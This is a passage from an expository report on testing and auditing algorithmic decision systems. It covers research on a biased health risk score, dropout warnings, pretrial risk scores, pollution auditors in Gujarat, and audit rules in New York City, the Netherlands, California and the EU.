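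The agency accepted much of the criticism. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chair of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own early work supported the finding that Black taxpayers may make up a larger share of those audited than of the population. In September he announced a substantial cut in postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits, and changes to how the agency selects claims to audit. With fewer of these audits, the disparity affects fewer people, but the ratio between the groups' audit rates may not change.

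### A health score that predicted cost

US hospitals and insurers use risk scores to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), examined one widely used commercial score at a large teaching hospital. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the next year, without using race as an input. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the extra help.

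The researchers had the scores, bills and medical records of about 6,100 Black and 43,500 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the developer could have compared scores with bills every year and found almost nothing wrong.

Comparing scores with the patients' health gave a different result. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results showed the same pattern. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. These lower bills gave Black patients lower scores, as if they were healthier.

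Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction by replacing the healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic entrants from 18% to 47%. They also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

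The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found the same problem. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers worked unpaid with the company on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is stronger evidence than a critic's recalculation alone, because the company had good reason to dispute the finding but reproduced it on much more data.

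Changing the target worked here because hospitals already recorded people's illnesses. Developers cannot make the same change when nobody records the outcome they want to predict, such as whether a family would cope without help.

### Who gets the records, and how far to trust them

Outsiders can use this method only if an owner agrees to it or the law compels disclosure. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries for its work on systems like Rotterdam's. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over the model file, after a year of negotiation, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023). The reporters got the training data only because officials had unknowingly left them in the source code of some charts. Access was easier in the hospital study, where the researchers got what they needed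 from a customer that used the score. The customer held medical records that the developer had not needed to test the score against costs.

The systems that outsiders manage to re-analyse are not typical. Amsterdam was open about its system partly because it had worked hard on fairness and had test results to show. An agency that has never tested its model, or that dislikes what it found, has more reason to refuse. The published cases therefore probably make system owners look more careful than they are.

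An institution that cooperates may still be unable to supply a complete record. When Amsterdam repeated parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate the original split between training and test cases. Without that split, nobody can be sure that a repeated test excludes cases the model was trained on. The city's figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions stayed much the same. The reporters had to trust the city's totals, but they saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

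The records may also contain the bias the outsider is looking for. In Amsterdam, staff decided which flags were right. Suppose the model flags 100 honest migrants and 100 honest Dutch people, and investigators wrongly uphold 20 flags against migrants and 5 against Dutch people. The records will show 80 false flags for migrants and 95 for Dutch people, and a tester will conclude that the model is harsher on the Dutch.

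Random checks like those in France and the United States prevent old suspicions from determining whose records exist, but an official still has to decide whether each person made a mistake, and may judge some groups more strictly. Having two officials judge the same files, with names and nationalities removed, would show how much their decisions differ. The hospital researchers had a better check in the blood tests, because the laboratory's results did not depend on what anyone had spent on the patient, although the tests covered only people whose doctors had ordered them.

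## Experiments on outcomes, human reviewers and paid auditors

Blood tests showed which patients the hospital score had overlooked, but not whether the extra help made anyone healthier. Records can't show what would have happened under another arrangement. Even Amsterdam's live pilot, which measured whom the model wrongly flagged, did not show whether anyone was better off as a result. To find out, researchers need two groups that differ only in what they are testing. The surest way to create them is to assign people or cases at random.

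### Why an accurate prediction may change nothing

A score can improve an outcome only if it leads staff to act differently and the new action helps. Suppose a school uses dropout scores to tutor an extra 10% of its pupils, and tutoring raises each one's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. The school's graduation rate will rise by half a percentage point. If the counsellors ignore the scores, or already know which pupils are struggling, the scores will not raise the graduation rate, however accurate they are.

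*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the employment programme likely to help each job seeker most. The caseworkers largely ignored it. The paper also describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising programme based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Those students received advice as well as predictions, so the trial is evidence for the programme as a whole but doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

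The people at greatest risk may also not be the ones who would benefit most from help. Suppose a school has 100 tutoring places. Among its highest-risk pupils, 40% will drop out without tutoring and 38% with it. Among pupils at moderate risk, 20% will drop out without tutoring and 12% with it. Giving the places to the first group would prevent two dropouts, while giving them to the second would prevent eight.

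Let X stand for what the school knows about a pupil, and let Y(0) and Y(1) be the pupil's outcomes without and with help. A risk model estimates E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help. To prevent as many dropouts as possible, the school needs E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected difference that help makes. Estimating that difference requires data on similar pupils who did and did not receive help. A school may still defensibly put the neediest pupils first, but it should know how many more dropouts it could prevent by choosing differently.

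### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Each year since 2012, Wisconsin's education department has predicted which pupils in grades 5 to 8, aged about 10 to 14, will finish high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System uses more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income and the make-up of the school. It labels pupils low, moderate or high risk, and the department advises schools to attend to the high-risk group first.

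*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. About 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of the high-risk ones. The AUC was 0.80. An owner who tested only the predictions would have reported a success with one serious flaw. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the system gave White pupils a score of about 35% and others about 60%. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have reached White pupils before others who needed help equally.

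Those graduation rates can't show whether the warnings helped anyone, because the high-risk pupils were struggling before the system labelled them. Perdomo and colleagues instead compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off between labels. In most cases the system adds 3 percentage points to a pupil's score, as a margin for error, and applies the high-risk label if the result is below 78.5%. A pupil with a score of 75.4% is therefore high risk, and one with 75.6% is moderate risk. Two such pupils are practically alike, and which label each gets is close to chance. If pupils just on the high-risk side graduate more often, the label is the likely reason.

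The researchers compared pupils within one percentage point of each cut-off, in districts whose staff looked at the scores at least once a year.

| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be large, roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school with a below-average graduation rate and one well above average. But the data are also consistent with no effect. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a study of this size would reliably detect only an effect of about 10 points or more. After nearly a decade of use, whether the warnings help is still unknown.

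The method also provides little information about pupils far from the cut-offs, such as those with the very lowest scores. It compares one label with another, rather than schools with and without the system. A counsellor who reads the underlying scores would treat 75.4% and 75.6% alike, so a comparison at the cut-off would miss any benefit of the system.

Trials that assign whole schools at random avoid some of these problems. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which about half of 73 Midwestern schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer pupils were chronically absent, but suspensions and the share of pupils with low grades did not change. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both trials were too short to establish the effect on graduation.

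### A simpler list that might do as well

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils whose data had not been used in training. For each model, they looked at the 11% of pupils with the lowest predicted chance of graduating on time, roughly the share that the state labels high risk. In the group picked using all the information, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group picked using only school and district facts.

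The individual model was better at finding future dropouts, but the difference might not change the number of graduates. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so either list would contain about 7,150 pupils. If help raised each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, there would be about 360 more graduates a year with either list. The second list needs no personal data, and it would let the state pay for smaller classes or better buildings in the schools that need them. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

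This argument assumes that help works equally well for pupils on both lists, which nobody has tested. Perdomo and colleagues note that pupils on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, so they may be closer to graduating and easier to help. A list of schools would also miss struggling pupils in successful districts. The result depends on how sharply Wisconsin's districts divide by income, and the researchers warn against applying it to a place like New York City. Other institutions could easily run the same test before paying for a complicated system, by checking how much it improves on a list drawn up from public statistics.

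### A risk score for judges

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a promise to return or to require a cash deposit. Many courts give judges a risk score to help them decide. New Jersey jailed far fewer people before trial after it adopted one, but it introduced wider bail reforms at the same time, so comparing the years before and after can't isolate the score's effect.

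*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment used there takes a person's age and criminal history and rates the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail. In 1,891 cases, the researchers decided at random whether the judge would see the recommendation.

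| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges moved a little towards the recommendation in individual cases, but they required cash bail about as often as before.

To find out whether the score improved judges' decisions, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, because nobody learns how a person held to bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment makes it possible to compare the decisions without knowing this. In a hypothetical experiment with 1,000 cases in each group, judges without the score release 750 people without bail, and 600 cause no trouble while 150 do. Judges with the score release 740, and 610 cause no trouble while 130 do. Because chance formed the groups, both should contain about the same number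 of people, N, who would cause no trouble if released without bail. Judges wrongly required bail from N − 600 people in the first group and N − 610 in the second. With the score, they therefore wrongly required bail from 10 fewer people, whatever N is, and wrongly released 20 fewer. The method works only if the people arrested don't know whether the judge saw the score, since knowing might change how they behave.

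In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in either kind of mistake, for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. One possible reason is that the score added little to what judges could already see in the person's criminal record. The data come from one county and cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method, with the final analysis still to come. But the finding is consistent with *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, which concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

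### Whether reviewers catch a system's mistakes

Many laws assume that a person who reviews an automated decision will catch the errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such laws and official guidelines from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Green concluded that the great majority of the research available at the time suggested people could not reliably provide the oversight the policies required.

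Green also argues that requiring human review can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency and the vendor blame a front-line worker when something goes wrong. Green thinks an agency should have to show, before it uses a system, that its form of review works, and should publish the evidence for the public to approve or reject. Green doesn't want agencies to drop the reviewer and let the software decide.

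The Dane County trial is more encouraging about human review, because judges did better than the formula would have done alone. No court followed the formula automatically, so the researchers could calculate only a range for the mistakes it would have made. Even at the end of that range most favourable to the formula, it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble than the judges did. Llama 3, a now outdated language model, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts.

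Whether the judges' decisions were better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is, as with the benefits agency's threshold. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judges if requiring bail unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. For violent crime, it favours them even if requiring bail unnecessarily is only about a third as bad. The evidence did not favour the formula at any ratio between 1 to 100 and 100 to 1.

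This result is unusual. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that for decades statistical predictions have usually matched or beaten experts' predictions in direct comparisons. The formula's threshold may explain part of the difference. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and its threshold depends partly on how much risk the local authorities will tolerate. If the threshold is strict, even good risk ratings would lead to cash bail in many cases where it is unnecessary.

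Seeing the recommendations also did not make the judges better at choosing which ones to overrule. They corrected a harsh formula by being less harsh in general, which is useful but would not help with a tool whose mistakes are less uniform.

Discretion can also make decisions less fair. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without a money bond unless they gave a reason for doing otherwise. The same review cites Albright (2019), which found that judges became more lenient overall, but that the increase in leniency was larger for White defendants than for Black defendants, by 30% in the low-risk group and 62% in the moderate-risk group. White and Black defendants had fared about the same before the law. Other things may have changed in Kentucky at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

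An agency can't judge its reviewers by how often they overrule the system. Suppose two reviewers each check the benefits tool's 600 flags, of which 480 are wrong.

| | Wrong flags cleared | Correct flags cleared | Total cleared | Precision of the remaining flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 240 of 480 | 60 of 120 | 300 | 20% |
| Reviewer B | 336 of 480 | 24 of 120 | 360 | 40% |

Reviewers A and B both overrule the tool in at least half the cases, but A does no better than chance, while B doubles the precision. The agency could tell them apart by slipping in cases whose correct answers it already knows, then counting how many of the tool's mistakes each reviewer finds and how many correct flags each one clears.

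An experiment on outcomes would need a fair number of cases, because a good decision can turn out badly. If a reviewer has an 80% chance of being right about a case and the software has a 70% chance, the reviewer should overrule the software. The reviewer will still be wrong one time in five, and someone who looked only at that case might conclude that the reviewer should have trusted the software.

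According to *Man and Machine*, researchers still know little about how judges respond to AI advice or how their responses vary between judges and courts. Even less of the evidence is about other officials. For example, the evidence can't settle whether Australia should lift the ban on overriding its aged-care tool.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence that auditors soften their findings for paying clients comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a 1996 court order, plants with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state pollution regulator.

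The rules already included several safeguards. Auditors needed degrees in relevant subjects and had to renew their certificates every two years. Each team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

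Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different way of choosing and paying auditors. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from other institutions repeated the measurements after 20% of the visits, typically within a week. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

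The repeat measurements showed how often auditors had understated plants' pollution. This table gives the share of readings for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, that fell just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

According to J-PAL, the research network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Duflo directs, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the particulate limit, but 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to submit a false reading.

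The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average particulate levels were above 250 parts per million in the control group and below 200 in the treatment group, against a limit of 150. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that emissions fell by 28% overall. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper audits and repeat measurements cost about $580 more per plant each year. They thought the benefits were probably larger than the cost, but the benefits were too uncertain for them to be sure. Gujarat has since adopted key parts of the system, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

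The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund might have achieved much less if nobody had repeated their measurements. The new fee was also nearly twice the usual price, and some auditors may have reported more accurately just because they could afford to do the work.

A second experiment in Gujarat helps explain why the plants responded. The researchers had recently retired officials carry out extra government inspections at a randomly chosen half of a larger group of plants. Inspections rose from about 1.4 a year to 3.1, and the regulator sent these plants more than twice as many violation notices. But costly penalties, such as closure, hardly increased, and in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think there were too many steps between an inspection and the threat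 of punishment.

### From chimneys to decision systems

Writers on AI audits rely on the Gujarat experiment because little other evidence is as good. Raji, Xu and colleagues use it in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) to argue that, ideally, the audited organisation should neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly. Less rigorous studies of other industries point the same way. Car owners tend to avoid emissions-testing stations that fail their vehicles, and stations with more to gain from selling owners other services pass more cars that should fail. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before.

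Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditors of AI systems, or that a central fund pay them. They also propose an oversight board like the one the United States created for company auditors after the energy firm Enron collapsed. The board would set the scope and standards of audits and could punish auditors who broke the rules. It would also decide whether auditors may sell other services to the same clients and whether clients must change auditors periodically. The evidence on such rotation is mixed, because a new auditor may be less attached to the client but takes time to understand the system.

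For the benefits tool, this might mean that every vendor of such tools pays a levy and the regulator picks the auditor at random from an approved list. If the auditor reviewed 400 case files, a second team would re-read 80 of them without seeing the auditor's conclusions.

The Gujarat analogy holds best for the auditor's motive, which is the same whether the client runs a dye works or sells fraud-detection software. It is weaker for measurement, because particulate levels have a legal limit and an agreed method, and a second team can measure the same chimney a few days later. Reviewers of a decision system may disagree about which flags were wrong, and the law rarely says how many wrong flags are too many. A second team could find files that the first had misread, but it could not show that the first had measured the wrong thing.

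An auditor of software can also please a client without reporting anything false. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue's audit covered only the documents for a single assessment and included no independent test of the data or models. Assigning the auditor at random would not have widened the audit if the company still controlled its scope and the auditor's access. Random assignment also requires enough auditors who can do the same job equally well. Most of the plants in Gujarat were textile works with similar boilers and drains, but a software auditor who understands a benefits rule may know little about a model that predicts hospital stays.

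Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and sometimes did, so honest audit reports gave owners a reason to expect penalties. If nobody can restrict a faulty decision system, better-paid and more independent auditors may have no more effect than the extra inspections did in Gujarat.

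## How often independent validation is required, and how often it is done

Few owners of automated decision systems have a duty to hire auditors like the one a court order imposed on Gujarat's most polluting plants. Most rules that mention testing let the owner or developer do it, and some only require the owner to report that it has a system.

| Rule | Who must test | Who checks the tester | What the public sees | If nobody tests |
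|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring-tool law | An independent auditor hired by the employer | A city department, mostly after complaints | A summary of the results | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| US rules for federal agencies' high-impact AI | The agency | The agency's chief AI officer | A list of uses and a summary of waivers | The agency must stop using the system |
| US insurance commissioners' model bulletin | The insurer | The state regulator, when it examines the insurer | Nothing | Only the penalties in existing insurance law |
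| EU AI Act, for credit, insurance and benefits | The developer | A national authority | An entry in an EU database | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's inventory law | Nobody | Nobody | A yearly inventory | No penalty |

US bank guidance also calls for validation, but supervisors no longer criticise a bank just for ignoring it.

### What Dutch agencies reported, and what auditors found

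The Netherlands Court of Audit has tested government algorithms itself and has also asked agencies about theirs. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) assessed nine algorithms against requirements the auditors had drawn up on matters such as bias, data protection and control over performance. Three met them all. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that checks passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the photographs were judged correctly. The police had not checked for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

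Nine algorithms are too few to show how common such faults are. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, the share of all government algorithms that would fail could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) surveyed 70 organisations, which listed 433 AI systems (*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, 2024).

| What the organisations reported | Systems | Share |
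|---|---|---|
| In use, but nobody knew whether it met expectations | 42 of 120 | 35% |
| In use or on trial, with a risk assessment | 132 of 287 | 46% |
| Rated high-risk, with no risk assessment | About 10 of 30 | A third |
| Listed in the public Algorithm Register | 22 of 433 | 5% |

The share of systems that anyone had validated was probably well below 46%. Most of the assessments were privacy reviews, and some were quick scans. A privacy review examines how a system uses personal data, so the benefits tool could pass one even though four in five of its flags are wrong. The court did not check the assessments or the organisations' other answers.

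Organisations may also have left systems out. One told the court that it could buy software without knowing that the software contained AI. If the organisations had overlooked 100 systems and assessed none of them, the share with a risk assessment would fall from 46% to 34%. Surveys like this probably overstate testing, because respondents can count a superficial check as a test and are more likely to forget systems that nobody has examined.

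The organisations also rated their own systems under the EU AI Act, which imposes more duties on riskier systems. They put 155 of the 287 in the lowest category. Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, pointed out in the Court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that agencies have an incentive to choose that rating because it spares them the stricter requirements. Many of the ratings may be right, since about two-thirds of the 433 systems did internal work such as transcribing speech.

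### California's count went from none to six

California's agencies must tell the state's technology department each year about any high-risk automated decision systems they use. In 2025 they reported none. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026) lists six in use, one in development and one that an agency had tried and dropped. Three of the eight assess people's needs for rehabilitation, three are in education, one looks for unemployment insurance fraud and one analyses pictures of cannabis packaging.

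The new list includes systems that officials had failed to report the year before, according to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026), so the increase does not mean that agencies adopted six systems in a year. Six more agencies reported systems but withdrew the reports after deciding that the systems did not meet the legal definition. Those decisions may be correct, but an agency that reads the definition narrowly has less to report.

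The California Department of Technology says the four agencies with systems on the list have introduced controls to reduce the risks. An agency can have such controls without knowing how often its system is wrong.

New York City likewise relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to a City & State (2026) article on a state audit. A city spokesperson replied that the latest yearly report documented a record number of tools. GovTech describes another audit by the same state comptroller, which found too little central guidance and oversight of AI in New York's state agencies. Their uses of AI include monitoring prisoners' telephone calls and catching fraudulent driving licence applications.

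### Federal agencies and Australia

In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. They must test each system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Someone in the agency who did not help build the system must review the impact assessment.

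An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Few other rules impose such a direct consequence for a missing test. But the agency decides which systems are high-impact, supplies the reviewer and grants the waivers. Even if agencies reported that every high-impact system had met the deadline, outsiders would still need to know how many systems the agencies had not classified as high-impact, and why.

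Australia's government moved to regulate automated decisions in July 2026, with the Attorney-General in charge, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The employment department had deferred its own rules on penalties for job seekers so that they would fit the new law, so people whose payments had been cancelled by software had to wait for both the law and the rules.

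### Insurers report on their own testing

US states regulate most insurance. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, which about half the states have since issued in some form. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for its AI systems, validate them and retest them for drift. An insurer that buys a system should seek the right to audit the vendor. The bulletin does not call for testing by an outside party. It would also have little effect on tools such as nH Predict in Medicare Advantage, where federal law overrides most state rules.

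The association has also surveyed insurers, and in results published in 2025, 84% of 93 health insurers reported using AI or machine learning. Earlier surveys found that 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers used it, planned to use it or were exploring it. Such widespread interest makes testing important, but surveys are a poor measure of how much testing insurers do, because an insurer that only compares two spreadsheets once a year can truthfully answer that it tests its models.

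The association has since written an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires for examiners to send to insurers. The questions cover how many AI systems an insurer has, how it governs them, and the details of its high-risk systems and their data. Twelve states signed up to try the tool in 2026. It should let regulators compare insurers' answers, but an examiner would still have to request the test files and repeat some of the work to check whether those answers are right.

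Colorado has gone further with a 2021 law that forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. Life insurers have had to document their testing and report to the state since the first rules took effect in 2023, and the state extended the rules to car and health insurers in 2025.

A draft rule from 2023 also specified a test for life insurers. The insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare approval rates. If it approved 80% of White applicants and 74% of Black applicants, the gap of 6 percentage points would exceed the draft's limit of 5. If the gap was also unlikely to be due to chance, the insurer would have to find out which data had caused it. A fixed test makes it harder for an insurer to choose a method that favors it, but the insurer would still run the test on its own records.

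### New York City's compulsory outside audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of requiring companies to hire outside auditors. Since July 2023, an employer that uses a tool covered by the law to choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

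The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and sex that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men, or 30%, and 45 of 180 women, or 25%. The women's impact ratio is 25/30, or 0.83. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing that figure, although the employer may still be breaking other laws.

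The audit also does not show whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so even full compliance would fall short of validation. An employer that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In autumn 2023, 155 students looked for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice to candidates.

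These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools at all. Others may have decided that the law does not cover their use. It applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and a small change in them can determine whether the law applies. For example, the law does not apply if the tool's score counts for 40% of a hiring decision, an interview for 40% and references for 20%, but it does if the employer raises the score's weight to 45% and lowers the interview's to 35%.

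Of the 267 employers in the study that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The share of covered employers that posted one could be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used covered tools, to 100%, if only those 14 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside an employer can tell whether it has complied.

Twenty-six employers answered the researchers' questions, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, an effect of the law that a count of audits would not show.

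### The audits that employers published

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but this may understate how common low ratios are, because some employers apparently do not publish their audits. In a companion study, people in the audit industry told interviewers that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed an audit with two low ratios from its website, though it may have stopped using the tool.

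Selective publication could easily produce such figures. Suppose auditors examine 100 tools and half fail the four-fifths rule. If employers publish all 50 favourable audits but only two unfavourable ones, 96% of the published audits will be favourable.

Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit result. The law requires them to publish the audit but does not protect them from its use as evidence in court. A discrimination lawsuit that uses it could cost much more than the fine, which is at most $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a whole year.

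Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, after hundreds of hours of searching. The city keeps no central list, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Almost all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, but the law does not cover all such software.

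Many of the audits lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. It also advances 200 of 400 people who did not state their sex. If the 200 it advanced were all men and the 200 it rejected were all women, the true ratio would be 0.64. That is an extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below four-fifths.

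Some of the measures also do not match how employers use the tools. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. An employer with 1,000 applicants may interview only the top 50. Men and women could be equally likely to score above the median even if nearly all of the top 50 were men.

### Who checked the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

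DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comptroller's staff also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

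The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The second point is reasonable, but a department that rarely looks for violations and loses most complaints about them would not see such evidence even if violations were common.

The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review the audits more closely. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up ways to find violations nobody has complained about, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to start investigations itself, but the comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though their firm sells these audits and benefits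 if employers expect it too.

### Europe leaves most testing to developers

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes systems as high-risk if they score people's creditworthiness, assess risks or set prices for life and health insurance, or decide who is eligible for public benefits. Software for detecting financial fraud is exempt from the credit category.

Developers of these systems must manage the risks, test the systems against measures chosen in advance, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. For credit, insurance and benefits, the developer can check its own compliance and sign a declaration, with no outside assessor. Public bodies must assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Banks and insurers must do the same if they use such a system for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They all send the results to a national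 authority, which can demand documents and impose fines, although each country decides whether to fine its public bodies.

A developer can argue that a system on the EU AI Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow preparatory task. The Act does not allow this argument for systems that profile people, so a credit scorer has less room to avoid its duties than a New York employer.

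Simple systems may fall outside the Act. The Algemene Rekenkamer explains that AI in the legal sense infers how to produce its results, whereas many algorithms follow instructions that people wrote. It gives the example of a decision tree that applies the rules in the law to determine who should receive a benefit, which is an algorithm but not AI. On that reading, the Act would not cover the benefits tool's one-twelfth rule or Robodebt's averaging.

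These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to new high-risk systems and from August 2030 to those already in government use. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the 2026 date to 2 December 2027. After the 2024 survey, the Dutch government had assured the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the Act would make risk assessments compulsory for high-risk systems, but the postponement lets agencies go without them for longer.

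### The case against requiring audits everywhere

Critics of broad audit requirements worry about the burden they impose. In the Dutch survey, one organisation complained that its developers spent so much time accounting for their systems that it could paralyse the work. Many others found a full assessment slow and were unsure when they had done enough, so some began with a quick scan. The requirement can then become a formality: the organisation fills in the shorter form, and researchers may later count it as a risk assessment in a survey.

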